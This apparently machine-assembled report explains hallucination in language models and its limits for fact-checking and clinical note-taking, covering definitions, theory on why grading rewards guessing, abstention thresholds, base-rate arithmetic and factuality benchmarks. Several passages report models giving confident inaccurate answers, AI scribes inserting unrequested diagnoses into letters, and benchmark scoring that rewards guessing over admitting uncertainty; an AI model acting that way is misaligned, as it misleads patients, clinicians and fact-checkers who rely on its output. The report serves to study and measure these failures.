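# Hallucination as a limit on using generative AI for misinformation detection and medical work: evidence and open problems

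## What hallucination is, and the two uses it may limit

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false or that its source material does not support. Such statements do most harm when people act on them, as in fact-checking and medical care. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT matched the clip to footage, supposedly posted by an Israeli outlet in October 2024, of a residential building burning on "Corkidi Street" in Tel Aviv. In medicine, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) described a healthy London man who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and whose AI-written record summary listed Type 2 diabetes, likely angina and several drugs with doses. The summary gave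 the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City, and the man later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening.

### What counts as a hallucination

The definition covers two kinds of error. A factual error conflicts with the world, as the street in Tel Aviv does. A faithfulness error conflicts with the document that the model had to use, or goes beyond it, as the diabetes does. Often one statement is both. But if a hospital letter contains a wrong dose and the summary repeats it, the summary makes only a factual error. If the summary adds the patient's blood group, which the letter never mentions, that is a faithfulness error even when the blood group is correct. Early research on text generation used "hallucination" only for unfaithful output, as Kim, Gal and colleagues recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). The wider sense came in with large language models,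 which often answer without a source document.

Errors also include both errors of commission, which state or recommend something wrong, and errors of omission, which leave out something the reader needed. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark of chatbot answers to civic questions, several models gave rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom without saying that they don't apply everywhere. Most definitions of hallucination cover only commission, so a tool can have a low hallucination rate and still leave a patient's allergy out of a letter.

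Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory without any intent to deceive, and others prefer "fabrication". Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" more narrowly. They reword a question in several ways that add no information. If the model gets it wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If some rewording leads to the right answer, they call it a semantic illusion, after the trick question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

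These choices change published numbers. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then counted hallucinations among questions that two small models had answered wrongly. When every instruction simply asked for an answer, 98% of those questions counted as hallucinations. With the same models, adding one instruction that allowed "I don't know" lowered the share to 68%, because a question that drew an expression of doubt and never a right answer no longer counted.

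Medical error counts vary in a similar way. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted errors in the notes of three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. They re-reviewed the same candidate errors under four standards, because the total depends on how strict the reviewer is. They also had to estimate how many distinct errors their 618 findings represented, since one mistake can produce several findings. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know the definition, instructions and review standard used for each.

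### How a model writes, and what engineers add to it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's internal numbers, first so that these probabilities fit a very large body of text, and then so that the answers resemble those that people or automatic tests reward. These rewards can favour a guess over abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know). The basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the facts. True and false sentences come from the same computation, so the false ones read just as well. According to *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), the main difference from human misinformation is that there is no belief or wish to mislead behind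 the statement. "Health Hospital" in "Health City" looks like filler text from a sample form, which fits the blank but does not name a real hospital.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software turns the user's question into a search, collects passages from the web or a private library, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text, often with links. This method can supply facts newer than the training data and gives readers sources to check the answer against. But it also brings in any errors in the documents. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Sources may also contradict each other, and a model can misread an accurate one.

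A verification layer is a separate step that checks a model's output, statement by statement or as a whole, before anyone relies on it. In a typical design, software splits the answer into single statements, looks for evidence for each, and removes or marks those that lack support. The checker may be a second language model, a database lookup, or a person. A second model can also hallucinate, and people get tired or distracted. In the London case, according to the health service, a member of staff spotted the mistakes in the summary but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Omissions are harder to catch by checking each statement, because a missing allergy leaves no statement to check, so someone has to go back to the source to find them.

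### The work of a fact-checker

Research systems for fact-checking work in roughly the same order as a person would. They usually detect a claim, retrieve evidence, verify the claim and explain the result, according to *Hallucination to Truth*, a literature review by Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025).

Fact-checkers first choose which claims to check, searching speeches and posts for statements that matter and that evidence could settle. A model can do some of this work. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a European project, AI4Trust, whose staff prompted a model to look for 42 common traits of disinformation, such as hints at a secret group of conspirators. Jevin West's group at the University of Washington uses models to label the larger story behind thousands of separate posts. A hallucination at this step is a claim that nobody made. Full Fact encountered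 one when Grok, the chatbot on X, attributed to the New York mayor Zohran Mamdani a remark that Britain had "lost its moral compass". A checker who started from that output would lose time looking for a quotation that does not exist.

Next the checker looks for evidence. A model can write search queries, read the results and pick out passages, but it may invent a source or cite a real one that does not support the point. The Glasgow answer failed at this step. It was persuasive because it gave a named outlet, a date and a street, which are the details a checker hopes to find.

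The next step is claim verification, which means giving a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Full Fact recorded several models accepting a fake image of an aircraft window as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. A verdict can be wrong even when the model invents nothing, because the model may misread sound evidence or the claim may be ambiguous, like "Mark Carney is prime minister", which is true only of Canada. Some developers therefore design their systems to abstain when the evidence is weak. Dubawa, a WhatsApp bot from a Nigerian journalism nonprofit, reports that there is insufficient evidence when it finds no coverage in reputable media, and the journalists can then investigate. When a system gives a confidence level with its verdict, the figure is useful only if the system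 is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right.

The last step is the explanation, which gives reasons and links so that a reader can judge the verdict. The explanation can contain false details even when the verdict is correct. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as proof. A test that scores only the verdict would count that answer as correct.

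OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's trial because its staff had reached the models through developer channels, which the companies do not consider typical of ordinary use. Google added that its models in the trial were out of date. The examples are good evidence of the forms that errors take, but weak evidence of how often today's users encounter them.

### Four medical tasks

Question answering is the task closest to ordinary chatbot use. A patient or doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the model answers from its training or from retrieved documents. Hallucinations here are mostly factual errors, such as an interaction that does not exist or a trial that nobody ran. Omissions also matter, such as when an answer is right for most adults but does not mention pregnancy. Shao argues that models are more reliable where training data are plentiful and experts agree,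 which would make them more reliable on common questions than on rare ones. Without retrieved documents, the person asking has no source text to check the answer against.

When a model summarises a record, it has a source, so its summary can be judged for faithfulness to that record. Researchers at Imperial College London built an application in which GPT-4o-mini drafts a discharge summary, the document that reports on a hospital stay once the patient leaves, and a clinician edits the draft before signing it. The false diabetes is an example of commission in this task. Omissions can be just as serious. The Imperial researchers point to missing diagnoses, unclear treatment plans and overlooked follow-ups, which create gaps in care just as the patient goes home. Every summary leaves things out, so counting omissions requires clinical judgment about what the next doctor needed.

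AI scribes record a medical visit, transcribe the conversation, and condense the text into a note or letter. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose specialist wrote to her family doctor that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken any. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. The specialist could not establish exactly how the error occurred but suspected the dictation or transcription. Such uncertainty is common with scribes, because misheard and invented words look the same in the written note. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

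Other scribe errors involve no mishearing. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) retells a case from the study by Fox and colleagues in which a clinician in a mock consultation proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded the splint, which had been discussed, as applied and left out the change of plan.

Advising on treatment means recommending a drug, a dose, a test, or a decision to wait. In an early example of hallucination in this work, GPT-3, a 2020 model, made up fluent prescriptions from incomplete clinical details (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026, *Hallucinations in LLMs*). A good doctor would have asked for the missing details. Advice that contains no false statements can also do harm if it leaves out something important, such as the need to go to hospital that night.

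Note-taking tools can easily cross into this task, so a doctor may receive a suggested diagnosis from a product they think only writes notes. In its *Case studies*, the Australian regulator Ahpra describes an AI scribe that added a plausible diagnosis of its own to a referral letter. In Ahpra's view, such a tool meets the definition of a medical device and needs approval as one. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that a government review found scribes on the market that propose diagnoses or treatments, some of which may breach the law.

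### When errors block a use

Precision and recall measure how well a tool detects false claims or ill patients. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually false or ill, and recall is the share of false or ill cases that the tool flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are false or ill. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are false, a base rate of 2%, and that a tool flags 180 of them. Its recall is 90%. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 true posts, or 490 posts, its precision is 180 out of 670, or 27%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 95% on a test set in which half the posts are false. Plain accuracy can mislead even more, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 98% of the original posts correctly. Rahman and colleagues warn that the standard measures can mislead in this way when true and false items are unequal in number.

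Even a well-measured error rate is not enough to determine whether a tool is fit for a job. Hallucination rules out a use when the harm from uncaught errors exceeds the tool's benefits, compared with what people would do without it. The judgment therefore also depends on how much harm an error does, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and how good the alternative is.

Some hallucinations do much more harm than others. An invented street in a reporter's working notes may waste an hour, while an invented illness in a medical record can influence appointments and prescriptions for years. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury when the letter was sent, and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would affect her case.

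Whether anyone catches the error depends on who reads the output and what they already know. Green found the mushrooms when she read the letter after it had gone out. The London patient discovered his mistaken diabetes diagnosis through a screening invitation, and a nurse at a routine blood test helped him trace it. A health service employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never notice such errors. Professionals have a different weakness called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Careful checking also takes time, and a doctor gains little from a summary if they must reread the whole record to trust it.

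The alternatives to generative AI also have faults. People who do not ask a chatbot about a rumour will often use a search engine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Professional fact-checkers do not always agree either. Gavi cites a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64% of the time. In the clinic, the alternative to an AI scribe is a doctor who types during the appointment or finishes the notes after hours. Gefen reports a study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so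 the scribe may not account for the whole drop.

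## Theory: why models guess, and how much error a use can bear

Chatbots rarely misspell words, but they invent dates, streets and diagnoses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to what a model can learn from its training text. It argues that the first stage of training leads a model to produce false statements even when the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the group published a later version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026.

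### Writing a statement and judging one

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which writes statements. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the easier task of judging whether a plausible statement is valid. Half the statements in their test come from the source of the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training because it already gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, a probability above 1/|E| counts as "valid" and anything lower as "error".

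Let *err* be the share of the model's own output that is false, and *misjudged* the share of test items it gets wrong. For any base model,

err ≥ 2 × misjudged − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training source.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, in which each false statement has a share of 1/(2|E|). If the model misjudges a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the statement more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

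The two correction terms come from the opposite mistake, a valid statement to which the model gives a probability of 1/|E| or less. There are only |V| valid statements, so the low-probability ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. If low-probability statements make up the same share of the model's output as of the source's text, any part of that share beyond |V|/|E| must be false. The last term, δ, allows for a model that does not match the source. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements with a probability above 1/|E| and the share of the source's text made up of those same statements.

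Both corrections are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is about 0.5%. Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. Leaving the corrections aside, a model that misjudges 1% of items will make errors in at least 2% of what it writes. If it does no better than chance on some class of statements, nearly everything it writes in that class will be wrong.

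A model learns to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays do not. Letter counting also follows a pattern, but one that is hard to learn for a model that reads text in tokens. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A summary that contradicts a patient's record probably resembles the miscounted letters more than an unknown birthday, because the right answer was in the text the model was given.

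### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, a base model should give a false date for at least about 20% of birthdays.

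The number of people who appear only once in the text matters because it indicates how many people the text left out. The errors need not concern those who appear once, since the model may have memorised their dates. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a large sample consists of statements about people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source will concern someone new. The model can only guess the dates for those new people, and with 365 to choose from, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. That gives an error rate of 19.9% across all the further statements.

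The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is a little weaker. It subtracts the 0.5 points for valid responses, δ, and an allowance for random variation in the sample, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements. At 100 million statements the allowance is 1.5 points, so a model with δ = 0 errs at least 18.0% of the time. At one million statements the allowance is 11.8 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. At 10,000 statements the theorem guarantees no minimum, although the model's real error rate may be just as high. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 whose error rate, at 100 million statements, would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible for large training sets.

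The minimum error rate rises and falls with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. For national capitals, which any large body of text repeats many times, that share is near zero, so the theorem doesn't make any errors unavoidable. This fits Shao's view that models are more reliable on common medical questions than on rare ones. The usual dose of a common drug appears in thousands of documents, while an interaction between two rarely used drugs may appear in one case report. But the theorem assumes that each fact is independent of the others, and medical facts often aren't. Drugs of the same class tend to interact in similar ways, so a model can sometimes infer a fact that wasn't in its training data, but the same inference produces a plausible mistake when a drug is an exception.

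### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading works against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a model is asked for 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know and always guesses, it will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and still outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

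Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its grading instructions could score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls for changes to the main accuracy tests because a few extra tests of uncertainty would not outweigh them.

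Some experimental evidence supports the claim that rewards affect guessing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained three small open models with two kinds of reward. One gave credit only for right answers, while the other also penalized wrong answers and gave zero for abstaining. The researchers then tested the models on new questions from two datasets, with a penalty for errors. Training with the penalty gave better scores than training without it in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, on a scale where a right and a wrong answer are one point apart. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the models trained with the penalty had been trained for the scoring rule used in the test.

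### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold t is 0 and any guess is worthwhile. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. If a wrong answer about a drug does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, as some human exams state their penalty for wrong answers. A single model could then abstain more often on questions where errors do more harm.

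The formula has no penalty for abstaining, but in medicine abstaining is often harmful. A chatbot that declines to answer a question about chest pain may do more harm than one that gives a probable answer and advises calling an ambulance. If abstaining loses S points, the threshold falls to (L − S)/(1 + L). For example, if a wrong answer loses 9 points and abstaining loses 4, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

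For the 2026 article, the group tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The notes to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 as the models tested. The group scored each model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. Without the rule, the prompt was the same at every penalty, so the group used one set of answers for all four. The group also tried a consistency check, which takes two answers from the same model and replaces them with "I don't know" if they disagree.

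Whether such a check improves the score depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. The score loses one point for each right answer the check withdraws and gains L points for each wrong one. In the table's invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right, and the check then withdraws 50 right answers and 200 wrong ones.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Score without the check | Score with the check |
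|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 450 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 75% | −1,000 | −450 |
| 9 | 90% | −4,000 | −2,250 |

The check removes 40% of the errors but lowers plain accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. At penalties of 3 and 9, both versions score below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

A threshold is useful only if the system can estimate p. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-14B trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. With the threshold in the prompt, the model, without further training, answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. They then tried filters that release an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds the threshold. A filter based on the model's own confidence, adjusted on separate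 questions, released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A selector trained to recognise right answers did better, releasing answers to 30.9% of the questions, of which 14.5% were wrong.

The selector transferred poorly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered only 9.5% of them, 43.0% of those answers were marked wrong, and its score was slightly below the zero it would have received for never answering. The automatic grading was too strict: a partial human review found 40 correct answers marked wrong, but correcting those did not bring the score above zero. A hospital could not assume that a confidence filter tuned on exam questions would work on its patients' questions.

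### Is hallucination inevitable?

In 2024 Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable. They reasoned that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver must give a false output for some problem. The same year, Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a proof, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It covered facts that follow no pattern, but did not account for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

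Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or calculate, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. This is consistent with the 2024 proof, which applies only to calibrated models. By the bound above, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. The counterexample is also consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues, which concerns a system that has to produce the true value for every problem.

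In these proofs, calibration compares how often a model writes statements of a given probability with how often they appear in its training source. A doctor or fact-checker needs a different kind of calibration, in which the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always declines to guess unknown birthdays is not calibrated in the proofs' sense, because it departs from its training text, but its stated confidence can still be calibrated.

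The database program avoids errors because it answers so few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Abstaining therefore makes errors avoidable but the model less useful, and experiments are needed to measure how much less.

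Models often fail to abstain even when they carry a usable signal that they should. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model wrote its first word, they took its strongest tendency to begin an answer and subtracted its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

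Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to a small set of components. Components that promote answering act in the earlier layers of the network, and the later ones that promote abstaining are often too weak to reverse their effect. A small program trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Some false answers therefore occur because the model fails to use information it already has. The questions in this study had no answer or lacked the context for one, so the finding may not extend to real facts that a model never learned.

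### What the theorems leave out

The lower bound on errors for facts seen once in training does not account for documents supplied with the question. If a search finds a person's birthday, the model only has to copy it, and the share of such facts in the training text no longer sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

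The bound also applies only to base models, whereas the public uses models that have had much more training. Kalai and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A 20% minimum error rate for a base model is therefore not an estimate of a current chatbot's error rate. The theorems also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real training text does, and this can raise error rates.

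The theorems count a response as one error whether it contains one false statement or ten, and a wrong middle initial counts as much as a wrong dose. Omissions don't count at all if everything in the response is true. Anyone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job needs to know the number of items, the share that are false and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Looking for rare falsehoods

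Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 1% are false, and uses a checker that is right 90% of the time on both true and false posts. The checker flags 90 of the 100 false posts and 990 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

Precision depends on both the base rate and the checker's accuracy:

| Share of posts that are false | Checker right 90% of the time | Right 99% | Right 99.9% |
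|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

When falsehoods are rare, false alarms affect precision more than missed cases do. If the first checker caught all 100 false posts but still flagged 10% of the true ones, its precision would rise only to 9.2%. If it still missed ten false posts but flagged just 1% of the true ones, its precision would be 47.6%.

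Whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged post. If the platform automatically labels every flagged post as false, it wrongly labels 11 posts for every false one it catches. By the threshold rule, automatic labeling is worthwhile only if a wrong label does less than one eleventh as much harm as a correct label does good. If the flags go to human fact-checkers, the same tool may be valuable. At ten minutes a post, they could review the 1,080 flagged posts in 180 hours and find 90 of the 100 falsehoods, whereas checking all 10,000 posts would take 1,667 hours.

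### Many statements in one document

A medical note contains many statements, and a single wrong one can cause harm. If a note contains 30 statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. About 26% of such notes would contain at least one error.

If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text with ten statements has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and a text with 100 has a 63% chance. For notes of 30 statements, an error rate of 0.1% per statement would put errors in 3.0% of notes, and a rate of 5% would put them in 79%. A scribe could get only about one statement in 3,000 wrong if 99% of such notes were to be free of errors.

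Independence is a strong assumption, because one misheard drug name may cause errors in the medication list, the plan and the letter to the family doctor. A 1% error rate per statement would affect 1% of notes if each note were either entirely right or entirely wrong, but 30% if no note had more than one error. The average is 0.3 errors per note in every case, so converting a rate per statement into a rate per note requires knowing how errors cluster.

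Checking the notes has the same base-rate problem. A hundred such notes contain 3,000 statements, of which about 30 are wrong. A checker that is right 90% of the time would flag 27 of those and 297 correct ones, so again only 8.3% of its flags would be justified. A doctor would have to look into 324 flags to find 27 errors, and three more errors would go unflagged.

<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the brief asked for the SimpleQA results at penalties 0, 1, 3 and 9. Among these pages only the Nature article (S1) has them. According to the researcher's note, the research tool refused that article and said not to seek it elsewhere, so I did not use the S1 copy or its supplement (S3). The theorems come from the 2025 preprint (S2) and the experiment's set-up from the code notes (S7). The scores in the consistency-check table are invented for illustration, as the text states.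 The summary of Xu and colleagues (2024) is partly from general knowledge and should be checked. -->

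## Benchmarks of factual answers and of claim verification

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In hallucination benchmarks, a model usually answers short questions from memory, writes text based on a document, or decides whether evidence supports a claim. Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, partly because the tasks require different abilities and partly because each benchmark divides the number of errors by a different total.

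### Short questions answered from memory

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions on subjects from geography to television. GPT-4o and the Claude model of the time both scored below 50%. A model grader, which is a language model used to score other models' answers, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. If a model attempts A of the N questions and gets C right, this works out as

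F1 = 2C / (N + A)

Abstaining does not increase A, so it scores better than a wrong answer, but the penalty for errors is mild. One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 56%, that means any guess more than 28% likely to be right.

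Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in SimpleQA's key and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all the questions asked for a date. For *SimpleQA Verified*, the researchers, who worked at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected the key and rewrote the grader's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the new version in September 2025 with an F1 of 55.6%, close to its 55.1% on the original.

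Small decisions about marking moved the score by more than that. On the same 1,073 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when a range of values counted as correct for numerical answers. The choice of questions also affects the score. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and at the end they dropped questions that all the leading models got right. Scores on such a set are useful for ranking models, but the error rates greatly overstate how often a model would misinform someone asking ordinary questions.

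AA-Omniscience penalises guessing more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software, and science and engineering, at a level where only an expert would know the answer. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. A grader sorted the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The two main measures are

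Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

On the index, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, the threshold that Kalai and colleagues derive for a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate while making few errors.

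Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, and it warns against direct comparison with earlier scores. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and 79% of its answers right. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. In November 2025, on the original questions, the best of 36 models had an index of 4.8, and only three scored above zero.

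A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. In December, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that its index would also be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the models they first tested.

The table shows how much the measures can differ. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas.

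| Model and date | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31%* | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24%* | 73% | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12%* | about 57%* | 67 |

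Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to similar shares of the questions, 22% and 24%, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 73%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which made up 84% of the test for Haiku and 33% for Fable. Fable answered about four times as many questions correctly as Haiku.

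That person would still have had trouble telling which answers to trust. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Given its accuracy, about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, even though the prompt had invited it to abstain. Its accuracy was the highest the company had measured up to then, but it also guessed more than its predecessor, Fable 5, and the two effects cancelled out in the index.

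Artificial Analysis has partly made the change that Kalai and colleagues want in the main tests. Its general Intelligence Index ranks models on coding, science, office work and knowledge, and it now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the absence of hallucination.

General ability did not predict reliability well in the first results. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, scored better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was stronger overall. Models from three companies led in the six subject areas, so a hospital would learn more from the health scores than from the total.

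### Answers judged against a document

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard of how faithfully models summarise. Each model summarises a set of articles, and a detector program scores each summary from 0 to 1 according to how well the article supports it. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated:

Hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 / summaries produced

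Declining to write a summary lowers a model's answer rate, which is a separate figure. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the set holds more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and the last update was in May 2026. That was before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Among the models that CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* compared that month, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 5.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 9.3%.

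The detector is also a model and makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces a replacement, FaithJudge, in which a model grades a summary after being shown hallucinations that people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its judgments agreed with those of human readers notably better than existing automatic methods did. However, people must first mark up summaries of every article in the test, so a hospital could not use FaithJudge on its own records without doing the same for them.

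Neither detector penalises omissions. A model could copy out the opening sentence of every article and have a hallucination rate near zero.

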